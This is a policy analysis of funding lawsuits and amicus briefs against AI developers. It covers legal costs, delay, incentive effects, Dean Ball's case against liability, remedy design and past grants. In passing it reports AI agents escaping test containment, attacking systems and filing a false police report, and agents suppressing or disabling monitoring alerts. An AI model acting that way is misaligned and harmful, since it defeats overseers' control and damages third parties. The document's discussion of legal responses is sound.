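| Suit through discovery | $36.7 million by September 2026, with no ruling on the main question | One plaintiff, the *New York Times* |

### From a brief to a full case

The price figures for amicus briefs are mostly for briefs filed in the US Supreme Court. Legal Examiner's *What is an amicus brief exactly* gives one scholar's estimate that a typical brief takes 40 hours to write, which comes to $40,000 at $1,000 an hour. Muller (2024), in *Ideological Leanings in Likely Pro Bono BigLaw Amicus Briefs*, cites a lawyer who knew of briefs that cost $80,000 or more. Jacobin's *Supreme Court Lobbyists Don’t Want to Reveal Their Funders* (2025) gives a range that starts at $15,000. In one older case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report*, some groups paid nothing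 and others may have paid as much as $100,000.

A nonprofit with its own lawyers can do the work for much less. If a staff lawyer costs $150,000 a year, 40 hours of their time costs about $3,000. A brief with 28 co-signatories, like LASST's in the xAI case, probably takes much longer.

Large law firms also write many briefs for free. Muller found that the 100 largest US firms signed 928 amicus briefs in Supreme Court cases over four years. In 851 of these, the client was a nonprofit, a professor or someone else who probably didn't pay. But about a quarter of the 851 came from trade and professional associations, some of which may well have paid. A donor should still ask whether a firm would write the brief for free, though a firm that represents AI companies may refuse.

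A donor also needs to know who else is filing amicus briefs. In the Supreme Court cases that attracted any, the median number was ten. In October 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that supported its side against the *Times*, from library associations, law professors, a venture capital firm and the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

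Suing costs far more than filing a brief, even if the case ends early. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away engineers and encouraging them to bring trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. In June she dismissed it for good because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked her to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

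That sum is only what OpenAI asked for, and xAI is appealing the dismissal. Two rich companies may also have hired more expensive lawyers than a nonprofit would. But the figure gives a donor some idea of what two rounds of argument over a complaint can cost before trial.

The best published figures for a long case come from the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The newspaper has reported its spending on AI lawsuits separately since the start of 2024. That spending totaled $36.7 million by the end of September 2026, or about $3.3 million a quarter (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). The company defines the category as "certain lawsuits" over generative AI, so the total may include other cases (The New York Times Company, 2026). It excludes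 spending by OpenAI, Microsoft and the other news publishers in the combined proceedings.

Much of the work has been discovery, including disputes over training data and the records of millions of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI in July 2026. They accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles in its training data and ChatGPT's answers. If they are right, a defendant can greatly increase a plaintiff's costs by making evidence hard to find.

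The *Times* can afford its AI lawsuits, which cost $8.8 million in the first half of 2026, when its operating profit was $208.6 million, according to PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, so they would win $8.1 billion if every claim succeeded at the usual legal minimum of $750 per work. A safety group can't expect such a payout, and the same $36.7 million would pay for more than 900 amicus briefs at $40,000 each.

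### Costs beyond lawyers' fees

The would-be plaintiff who asked AI safety donors for help had a law firm working on contingency, but still needed money for expert witnesses, depositions (sworn interviews before trial), filing fees and the lawyers' travel. The listed expenses also included counselling, cybersecurity and, if necessary, bodyguards and a move to a safer place. The case was already taking up most of the plaintiff's time before the lawyers had filed it.

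A plaintiff who loses may also have to pay the other side's legal costs. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, but under federal trade secrets law, for example, a judge can order a plaintiff who sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's. OpenAI argued that xAI's trade secrets case "should never have been filed". The risk is greater in England, where the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. A donor to a British case, such as one brought with Foxglove, would have to budget for both sides' lawyers.

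Groups can face legal bills even if they sue nobody. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, LASST, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation (The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its defence against Musk's suit and suggested that the nonprofits had ties to him.

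Encode says it has never spoken to Musk or taken his money. According to its account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI sent a sheriff's deputy to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and demanded private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Legislators were still debating SB 53, the safety bill Encode had sponsored. Encode objected and refused to hand over the messages.

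OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had joined the dispute by siding with Musk, and that the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He added that delivery by a sheriff's deputy is standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon has a point about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, but this doesn't explain the demand for messages about a state bill. Many of the other nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed had not filed briefs for Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that the San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading the petition to California's attorney general. Critics of OpenAI could therefore need a lawyer even if they had stayed out of court.

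A subpoena is a bigger burden for a small group than for a company. Encode had three full-time employees, according to fundsforNGOs, so a few weeks of searching emails and drafting objections would have taken up much of its staff's time. The Midas Project, another nonprofit critic of OpenAI, received a nearly identical subpoena and says that insurers then refused to cover the group. A donor who pays $40,000 for a brief may also need to reserve money for costs like these.

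### Does delay decide the outcome?

The *Times* case is Wilf-Townsend's main example of why courts are too slow for AI. By May 2026 the docket, the court's numbered list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court was still far from resolving the case. In the first months of that year, the docket grew from entry 1,082, a request for records from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition.

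Both sides have since asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. The judge had not ruled by early November. The docket for the combined copyright cases had passed 2,100 entries by 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). This may not be the same count as Wilf-Townsend's.

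Wilf-Townsend thinks such delays favour the AI industry because fair use leaves judges a lot of discretion, and a judge who could reasonably rule either way will hesitate to rule against developers once much of the economy depends on them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned AI investments for 2026 roughly equal to the annual output of the world's 25th-largest economy. Developers also gain political support as they grow. In September 2026 the US government told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

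This is plausible, but the copyright cases can't confirm it. Judges may rule for developers because they find the fair use argument convincing. Judge Alsup accepted that argument in the Anthropic case only ten months after the authors sued, though by then investors had already put billions of dollars into AI.

The problem should also be less serious when the plaintiff asks for less. A ruling that training is illegal would threaten the whole industry, whereas an order to check users' ages or monitor test agents would not. Juries found against Meta and Google this year even though millions of people already depended on their businesses. So Wilf-Townsend's argument is a strong reason not to fund a suit to stop a developer from training its next model, but a weaker one against funding a suit that seeks a specific safeguard.

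Delay doesn't always help companies that use AI. Wilf-Townsend notes that health care companies may avoid AI until they know who is liable for mistakes. But legal uncertainty hasn't stopped AI developers from training on copyrighted material while lawsuits over it continue.

Some cases move faster. The authors who sued Anthropic reached a settlement in 13 months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reported in April that Musk's suit, filed in August 2024, was weeks from trial. The jury reached its verdict in May, too late to stop OpenAI's restructuring, which the company had completed in October 2025.

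A preliminary injunction can work much faster. In 2026, a judge quickly granted one to Anthropic after the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic could show that the label was already hurting its business. Someone who wanted to block a dangerous model would usually have to show, before seeing much of the developer's internal evidence, that the claim was likely to succeed and that irreparable harm was likely without an order. Judges refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's restructuring and xAI's request for one against California's training-data law. A preliminary injunction is therefore worth requesting when the danger from an AI system is specific and imminent, but a donor shouldn't fund a case that depends on getting one.

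Companies sometimes change their products long before a judge rules. Character.AI announced new safeguards on the day Garcia's suit became public, and OpenAI released parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In both cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers had by then done only a fraction of the work that a full case requires.

These early changes are the best evidence that a lawsuit can be useful despite the delays. But the companies chose the safeguards themselves and could later weaken them, since no order or settlement required them at the time. A company is also less likely to make concessions if it believes the plaintiff will run out of money. A donor might therefore get the most from the first few months of a suit, but only if the plaintiff can credibly threaten to continue for years.

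Internal documents tend to come out much later. In the *Times* case, a batch became public in September 2026, nearly three years after the newspaper sued. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that the material could lead to more lawsuits and help publishers negotiate licences. Documents about safety tests could be just as useful to legislators, but after three years they would probably describe models the company had already replaced.

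### Who pays if donors don't

Contingency lawyers pay for a case when they expect their share of the money to exceed their costs. Suppose a firm would spend $10 million on a case, has a 25% chance of winning, and would keep a third of the money recovered. It needs a recovery of $120 million to break even, because its share would be $40 million and a 25% chance of $40 million is worth $10 million. Few families have a claim worth that much. If the firm represented 50 families with similar claims and could use the same evidence for all of them without raising its total costs, $2.4 million per family would be enough. That helps explain why firms are willing to bring dozens of suits over ChatGPT.

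Contingency fees also give lawyers little reason to hold out for safer products, because a firm that takes a third of the settlement payment earns nothing from a promise to test models more carefully. Some laws reduce this problem. California courts, for example, can make the losing side pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who enforced an important public right. However, the lawyers must still fund the case until they win, and they get nothing if they lose.

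Rich plaintiffs such as Musk and the *Times* can pay for their own cases, but they also choose what to ask for. The *Times* would presumably be satisfied if OpenAI paid for its articles.

State attorneys general come closest to filling the funding gap. They use public money and don't need a share of the damages, so California could sue over OpenAI's escaped agents without a donor's help. But an attorney general has a limited budget and can lose interest after an election. Donors can sometimes help at low cost by paying for legal or technical research that makes a case easier to bring.

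Nobody has an obvious reason to pay for cases about near misses and other dangers that have not yet caused damage. A donor could hire lawyers, but often nobody has standing to sue. The money would be better spent on looking for someone who does, such as a company whose computers an escaped agent attacked, or on persuading an attorney general to act.

Other cases have a plaintiff with standing but little money at stake. For example, a customer might want a court to make a developer keep a published safety promise, and ask for only a token payment. A contingency firm would almost certainly decline. A donor could fund the case instead, but should decide at the start how far to keep funding it. The case might cost $1 million if the judge dismisses it early and tens of millions if the company fights through discovery.

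Amicus briefs on catastrophic risk are the cheapest work left for donors to fund. They bring in no damages, and the parties may have no reason to raise the subject. For instance, California's lawyers can defend the training-data law without discussing what a loss would mean for SB 53. A brief on that point costs about what the *Times* spends on its AI lawsuits in a day. These briefs are most needed in cases that would affect safety laws but that the safety groups' usual allies have overlooked.

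Donors can also pay the expenses of cases that contingency firms have already agreed to take. This can be a bargain, since the donor doesn't pay for the lawyers' time, which is the most expensive part. But a firm that expects a large fee may be willing to advance the expenses too, in which case the gift mostly reduces the firm's risk. Before giving, a donor could ask the firm to put in writing what it would do without the money.

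## When do lawsuits push AI companies in the wrong direction?

A lawsuit makes some risks more expensive for a company than others. Even a case that the plaintiff wins can leave people less safe if it makes the wrong risks expensive or punishes the company for being honest about risks.

### Damages don't always match dangers

Lawsuits give companies the most reason to fix whatever could cost them the most in court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has $5 billion in assets and can spend $20 million on one of two safety measures, each of which would use the whole budget. Better protections for teenagers would prevent $60 million in expected harm that the company would otherwise have to pay for. Stronger containment for test agents would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction is worth $200 million to society but only $5 million to the company,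 which can't lose more than it has. If damages were its only concern, the company would protect the teenagers, and it wouldn't pay for containment even if it had another $20 million.

Plaintiffs can make this worse by suing where others have already succeeded. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October shared lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Many of their claims resembled those that Meta had recently settled. This approach is efficient for attorneys general, but it adds pressure mainly where OpenAI already faced it.

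The parental controls that OpenAI cites in its defence may do more to impress a jury than to protect teenagers. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper et al., 2026) reports that few people have historically used such tools on digital platforms. Most users keep the default settings, so a safer default would probably protect more teenagers than a control that parents have to find and turn on.

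Chatbot suits harm containment only if the company diverts money or staff from it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that happens. The best response is to bring cases about the neglected danger too. California's suit over the escaped agents gives OpenAI a reason to spend on containment, which the chatbot cases don't.

### What clients and their lawyers want

A donor who pays for a lawsuit can't control it. Under US professional rules, a lawyer may take a third party's money only if the client agrees and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment. If a chatbot company offers a family a large payment in return for secrecy, the family can accept it, even if the donor funded the case to get internal documents published. A lawyer working on contingency may also favor accepting the offer.

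A confidential settlement can keep the public from learning whether a company has to do anything differently, as with Character.AI's settlement with Megan Garcia. But a grieving family has every right to end its lawsuit, and settling still costs the company money.

Donors can reduce the conflict by supporting plaintiffs who already share their aims. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco. LASST is one of the groups representing them. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs ask for an injunction and no damages, so nobody will be tempted to give up a change in conduct for a larger payout.

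### Candour becomes evidence

California's lawyers have made good use of what OpenAI published about itself. According to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta cites the company's early October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

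The four nonprofits rely on similar material. They quote Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect lawyers in countless AI cases to draw on "a historic paper trail".

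A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise staff to write less down. Chapman and colleagues report that technology companies are already ending research into the harms of their products because of legal and regulatory risk. They also cite cases in which tobacco and social media companies or their lawyers steered researchers away from particular topics. For catastrophic risk, discouraging research and record-keeping may be the most damaging side effect of litigation, because the public and rival developers learn about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models mainly from the companies that build them.

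Saying nothing is also risky. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that if OpenAI did stonewall the Attorney General, it is hard to believe that its public statements about transparency are sincere. Some disclosures are also compulsory. Anthropic, for example, can't leave major risks out of its share-offering documents just because a plaintiff might quote them.

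These pressures discourage a company from hiding what it knows, but they do less to make it look for problems. Subpoenas and whistleblowers can expose an incident the company concealed, whereas a test it never ran leaves no results to expose. A plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have run the test, but would then have to prove what it would have shown.

### Bad precedent

The nonprofits' suit is also a current example of the risk that a weak case sets a bad precedent. The groups want to halt further development by the five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

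The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which private parties can use only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The incidents they describe include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, but the direct victims of those incidents are not plaintiffs. The judge may also think that halting a whole industry is a job for legislators.

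A dismissal by the trial judge would not bind other courts, but a published decision on appeal would bind every trial court in California. Bonta sued OpenAI four days later in the same court, partly under the same law. He doesn't have to show that he lost money, so a ruling that the nonprofits hadn't shown such a loss wouldn't affect him. But a ruling that training a dangerous model is not an unfair business practice could seriously weaken his case.

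If the suit is dismissed, the nonprofits could limit the damage by not appealing. A defeat might also persuade legislators that the existing law is inadequate, and the suit has already put the companies' own warnings before a court. Still, the plaintiffs are asking for the order that judges are least likely to grant. A narrower request, such as an order to keep agents off the public internet during dangerous tests, would pose less risk to other plaintiffs' cases.

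### Dean Ball's case against liability

The policy analyst Dean Ball makes the most developed argument against using lawsuits to govern frontier AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that tort law can deal with many harms from AI, but argues that it cannot deal with harm that a developer's customers cause by misusing its models.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster uses a phone to cheat thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable. Ball doubts that a court could say which misuses of an intelligent machine were unforeseeable, because almost anything people do takes intelligence. He imagines a spring whose water gives apelike humans full intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything people later did with their intelligence,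 nobody would sell the water.

He also objects to letting judges and juries without technical expertise write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happen to reach them. He thinks "one bad ruling" could set the American industry back by much more than a month while it competes with China. Past experience gives him some support. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines, planes and sports equipment struggled to get insurance, partly because nobody could predict what courts would award. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

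Ball's last objection is that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money and is easiest to reach. A Chinese start-up built Manus, an AI agent with few safeguards, using models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. Ball argues that anyone Manus harmed would find Anthropic by far the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. He also expects liability to be especially hard on developers that let people download their models, because a plaintiff could always say that the developer would have had more control if it hadn't released the model for download.

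#### What defenders of liability can say

The story about the spring is a strong objection to strict liability, which Ramakrishnan rejects for a similar reason, but a much weaker objection to negligence liability. Someone who kept selling the water to a customer after learning that he was planning a murder would be much easier to call negligent than someone who sold it to a stranger. The eight states' claims that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks raise a similar question about what OpenAI knew and could have done.

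The comparison with telephones also leaves out the regulation that often comes with this protection. Ball himself points out that many of the industries that have it are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Frontier developers face far less regulation, so the same protection without similar rules would leave them with less reason to be careful than a phone company has.

Ball is right that juries know little about AI, but courts can draw on published standards, such as NIST's, rather than invent every standard. Weil points out that a regulator would have less evidence than a court. A single trial ruling is also unlikely to seriously disrupt the industry. Anthropic kept developing its models after it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Some donors to AI safety would welcome a delay, so part of the disagreement is about whether slower progress is bad.

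The Manus example is harder to answer. A US court may be able to hear a case against a foreign company that sells to Americans, but collecting the money would be harder. Liability could therefore give less careful developers abroad an advantage. On the other hand, Anthropic can refuse to supply a reckless customer. Ball also argues that a developer can sometimes prevent harm more efficiently than the police can. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, it would be better for the developer to block them than for the police to investigate each one.

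Ball's critique does not apply to the escaped agents. More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability" if a model escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers. A donor who agrees with Ball about misuse could still support a suit over careless testing.

#### Ball's alternative

Ball would replace liability for misuse with private regulation. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose one to audit them every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort suits over misuse by others, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the licence of any private body it found negligent. Every developer that body had certified would then lose immunity, which gives developers a reason to avoid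 the most lenient auditor.

This would put precautions in place before anyone was hurt, which lawsuits often fail to do. But annual audits are too infrequent for companies that may replace their models within months, and full immunity would remove a reason to be careful where misuse could do the most damage. Ball mentions a version that would limit the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. That version would address catastrophic risk much better.

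### How opponents are responding

Developers can also respond to lawsuits by asking legislators for protection. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is the clearest example. Donors therefore risk funding a suit that doesn't win but frightens developers into securing more legal protection than they had.

Federal officials have mostly attacked state AI laws rather than lawsuits. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing such laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had lobbied against the proposal, notes that it was rejected in July. In September the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its own powers to override state AI laws, and Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice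 Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Lawsuits against AI companies probably did little to provoke these efforts, but litigators still have to plan for them. If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down a state's chatbot law, claims under that law would fail. Claims based on negligence, public nuisance or general consumer protection are safer because those laws apply to every industry, although Congress could override them for AI.

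Safety groups may also face new opponents in court. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball was a nonresident fellow when he wrote his paper, set up a legal team called Frontier Legal Defense. The foundation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) lists the team's targets as "the concentration of power, incumbent rent-seeking, and government overreach in AI". The team plans to bring public interest cases and do legal advocacy and education. Its leader, Tim Hwang, was Google's first global policy lead for AI and later the chief lawyer at the AI company Inflection.

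These aims don't require Frontier Legal Defense to oppose every safety case, since many people who worry about catastrophic risk also worry about a few companies gaining too much power. But the team could well regard some state safety laws as government overreach. If it starts filing briefs against those laws, safety groups will have fewer chances to address a court unopposed.

Some people call for liability and then treat it as an argument against regulation, which safety groups may not like. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, describes this as a trend on the "technolibertarian right." Marcus wants both liability and regulation, as does Ramakrishnan. A donor should therefore be careful not to present a courtroom victory as proof that the courts can handle AI on their own.

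### Designing better cases and remedies

The simplest safeguard is to decide which court order would make people safer and then look for a case that could produce it. If the goal is better monitoring of test agents, a small claim from a company whose servers an agent attacked may be more useful than a much larger claim over a chatbot.

Lawyers can discuss settlement terms with the client before filing. The client might want an outside audit, or might refuse to keep safety documents secret. Writing these aims down helps everyone remember them when the company makes an offer, but the client must be free to abandon them. A donor who pays the expenses of the case can make it easier for the client to turn down a bad early offer.

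Protecting honest disclosure would probably take a change in the law, which could be modeled on rules in other fields. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Congress has also barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's voluntary incident report to prove fault, while still letting them demand the underlying logs and emails. If the rule protected the logs too, a company could hide the worst evidence against it by attaching it to a report.

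Chapman and colleagues propose making companies do the research instead. A court order or settlement would specify what a company had to measure, so the company could not avoid bad results by not looking. Chapman and colleagues also recommend a safe harbour that would stop companies from suing outside researchers, but this would not protect a developer that published its own failures.

In a May 2026 report, Tech Justice Law and research centres at Georgetown University and the University of Southern California argue that damages alone are unlikely to make products safer, because large companies can absorb the cost. They reviewed nearly 100 past remedies and consulted more than 60 experts. In Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*, Chapman suggests that courts use public health lawsuits as a model.

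The report is about social media and chatbots. The last column of the table shows how some of the report's proposals might apply to a developer whose test agents had escaped.

| Remedy | Earlier example | Possible use after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | Teams that oversee police reform, usually at the defendant's expense | Inspect test records and interview staff |
| Compulsory measurement | Rite Aid's yearly tests of its biometric surveillance for accuracy and bias | Count escapes and missed alerts |
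| Changes to pay | Opioid makers' agreement to stop rewarding higher sales | End bonuses for launching before safety tests are complete |
| Public document archive | Tobacco, e-cigarette and opioid settlements | Publish incident records, without details that would help attackers |

Chapman and colleagues leave out staff training, which US regulators often require, because it has not been shown to improve product design. They also reject remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, since people stop paying attention to repeated requests. They warn that companies may follow new internal procedures on paper without changing what they do, so they would combine procedures with direct changes to the product.

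The review supports these proposals with better evidence of what courts and settlements have required than of which requirements reduced harm. Even independent monitors, one of the central recommendations, have had mixed results in policing. Tech Justice Law also has an interest in stronger remedies because it represents plaintiffs in chatbot cases.

Compulsory measurement has to be supervised for years, and Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better placed to do this than private plaintiffs. A contingency firm that has collected its fee has little reason to keep checking a company's test records. A donor could fund technical experts to help an attorney general with this supervision, which might cost much less than the lawsuit that led to the court order.

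## How have funders judged litigation so far?

Few funders have publicly explained why they funded or rejected AI litigation. Funders gave no reasons for the best-documented grants, and most of the published reasoning is in comments on small fundraising appeals. Funders of animal welfare and climate litigation have published more information, including one attempt to estimate benefits per dollar.

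### Grants to LASST

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make, and has backed LASST's mix of briefs, records requests and whistleblower support two years in a row. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $278,000 for LASST out of $19.01 million, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $150,000 out of $34.33 million. LASST could collect $50,000 of the 2025 recommendation only if it raised the same amount from other donors by the end of March 2026.

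LASST's share of the money therefore fell from about 1.5% to 0.4%. The fund may have lost some confidence in LASST, or LASST may have asked for less or found money elsewhere. The fund gives no reasons for individual grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* explains how the fund decides on grants. For each round, the funders choose four to twelve evaluators but keep the final say. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators to decide how much money each should direct. Software then calculates the grants, and Tallinn can adjust them.

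The fund designed this process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator. Suppose one of six evaluators scores a legal group at 9 and the other five score it at 0, while all six score a research group at 3. A committee that ranked groups by average score would put the research group first, because the legal group averages only 1.5. Under the fund's process, the evaluator who favours the legal group can still direct some money to it.

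LASST seems to have benefited from this. In 2025 all of its money came from the six evaluators on the Main Track, one of three panels. The fund also allocates money through a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates. LASST received $11,000 this way in 2024 and nothing in 2025, when the simulated evaluator allocated $3.58 million in total. So LASST probably had a few strong supporters and little other support, although it may have received nothing from the simulated evaluator in 2025 because the Main Track had already given it enough. Evaluators can publicly object to a grant, but none objected to either of LASST's.

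Other groups involved in AI litigation received money in the same rounds.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | $278,000 | $150,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Center for Humane Technology | None listed | $468,000 |
| Foxglove | $5,000 | None listed |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 |

All of these grants were for general support, so they are weak evidence of how the fund values court cases. Encode, for example, mostly works on legislation. Foxglove, the British nonprofit, got the least, despite its record of taking governments and technology companies to court.

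In the last row, the Foundation for American Innovation received three times as much as LASST over the two years. Its legal team, Frontier Legal Defense, may oppose some of the laws LASST defends. The team did not exist when Tallinn made these grants, but a donor who gives general support to many policy groups can easily end up funding both sides of a case.

### Appeals to individual donors

The people who asked for money on public websites got more of an explanation, though not always one about the law. In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the training programme AI Safety Camp, posted the proposal on Manifund to support lawsuits over data, misuse of models and pollution. The request began with $40,000 for six months of Ellen's own pay. Further money would have gone to one of four other uses:

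- $40,000 for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer
- $45,000 to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI
- $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case
- $48,000 for two legal experts to spend four weeks comparing legal options in Europe

None of these sums would have paid for a trial. Ellen thought the field could absorb millions of dollars, and argued that injunctions were a proven way to restrain companies and required no new laws or international agreements. She said that funding lawsuits by artists and data workers would also repair their relations with people worried about extinction.

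A commenter called J C found this confusing. Suing companies seemed to J C more likely to cause conflict than working with them, and J C doubted that AI safety researchers had ever had much leverage over the companies to lose. J C also objected that Ellen was asking a community for money while regularly insulting it on social media, which J C saw as a poor sign in someone proposing to build coalitions. J C would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march.

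Kerry Vaughan made the only offer of money in the discussion, $500 to reward Ellen's courage in criticising the community. Neither Vaughan nor J C discussed whether any of the cases could win. *Twelve Lawsuits against OpenAI*, a later list, describes Trupia's case as stalled.

*Litigate for impact*, the appeal for expenses in a contingency-fee case, met a similar response. The would-be plaintiff had made an unproven accusation of a crime against the leader of an AI lab. *Litigate for impact* promised that the plaintiff would give 10% of any winnings to AI safety work, and that unspent donations would go back to donors or to groups that support insiders. Oliver Habryka, who helped to design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, advised against supporting it. He distrusted the poster's earlier activism and expected that lawsuits driven by the people involved would do harm, though he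 said he wasn't confident about this. Another commenter, who already knew of the case, found it promising and urged funders to look into it.

Both discussions were largely about the people asking for money, partly because donors had little else to judge. Ellen withheld details to keep AI companies from preparing a defence, and explaining the reasoning behind the other appeal would have interfered with the case. A donor could get around this by asking an independent lawyer to read the file in confidence and assess the case's chances. The plaintiff's lawyers would need to arrange this carefully, because sharing a confidential document with an outsider can give the defendant a right to see it.

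Donors have also had the chance to fund the opposite aim. On Manifund, *Evaluation of Court Decisions for AI-Related Lawsuits to Reduce S-Risks* proposes a watchdog that would grade rulings and file amicus briefs against precedents that slow Western AI developers. The applicant fears that s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, would grow if an authoritarian state such as China took the lead in AI. The applicant had spent about $30,000 on a law degree and had raised nothing from others in the previous year. As of April 2026, nobody had bid on the project or explained why not. The argument for the proposal depends on court rulings slowing Western developers enough for China to overtake them, and the copyright cases have shown no sign of that so far.

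### Legal Impact for Chickens

The most complete attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of strategic litigation comes from animal welfare. Legal Impact for Chickens is a small American nonprofit that sues companies over the treatment of farmed animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors, recommended the group in 2023 but declined to in 2025, even though its 2025 estimate of the group's cost-effectiveness was extremely high.

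#### The Costco case

The first lawsuit by the group Legal Impact for Chickens accused Costco's executives of neglecting chickens. It was a shareholder derivative case, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. The group spent $204,428 on it in 2022, and a judge dismissed it for failing to state a valid legal claim. Animal Charity Evaluators' review *Legal Impact for Chickens* (2023) nevertheless called the case "particularly cost effective", because it had attracted a lot of press coverage and might inspire similar suits.

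That judgment came from a scoring system. The evaluator's staff first rated each type of work from 1 to 7 on how promising it was, and gave corporate litigation 4.2. They then scored each achievement on its quality and on how much the charity had done per $100,000. They combined these two scores, multiplied the result by the rating for the type of work, and converted the product back to a scale of 1 to 7.

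| Achievement in 2022 | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the Costco case | $204,428 | 3.9 |
| Starting to prepare a suit against Case Farms, a chicken producer | $1,566 | 2.6 |
| Sending the US Department of Agriculture a comment on transparency | $1,566 | 2.2 |
| Speaking on seven podcasts | $4,556 | 1.9 |
| Giving talks at four law schools | $9,113 | 1.6 |

The charity's overall score, an average of these weighted by cost, was 3.7. Nearly all of it came from the Costco case.

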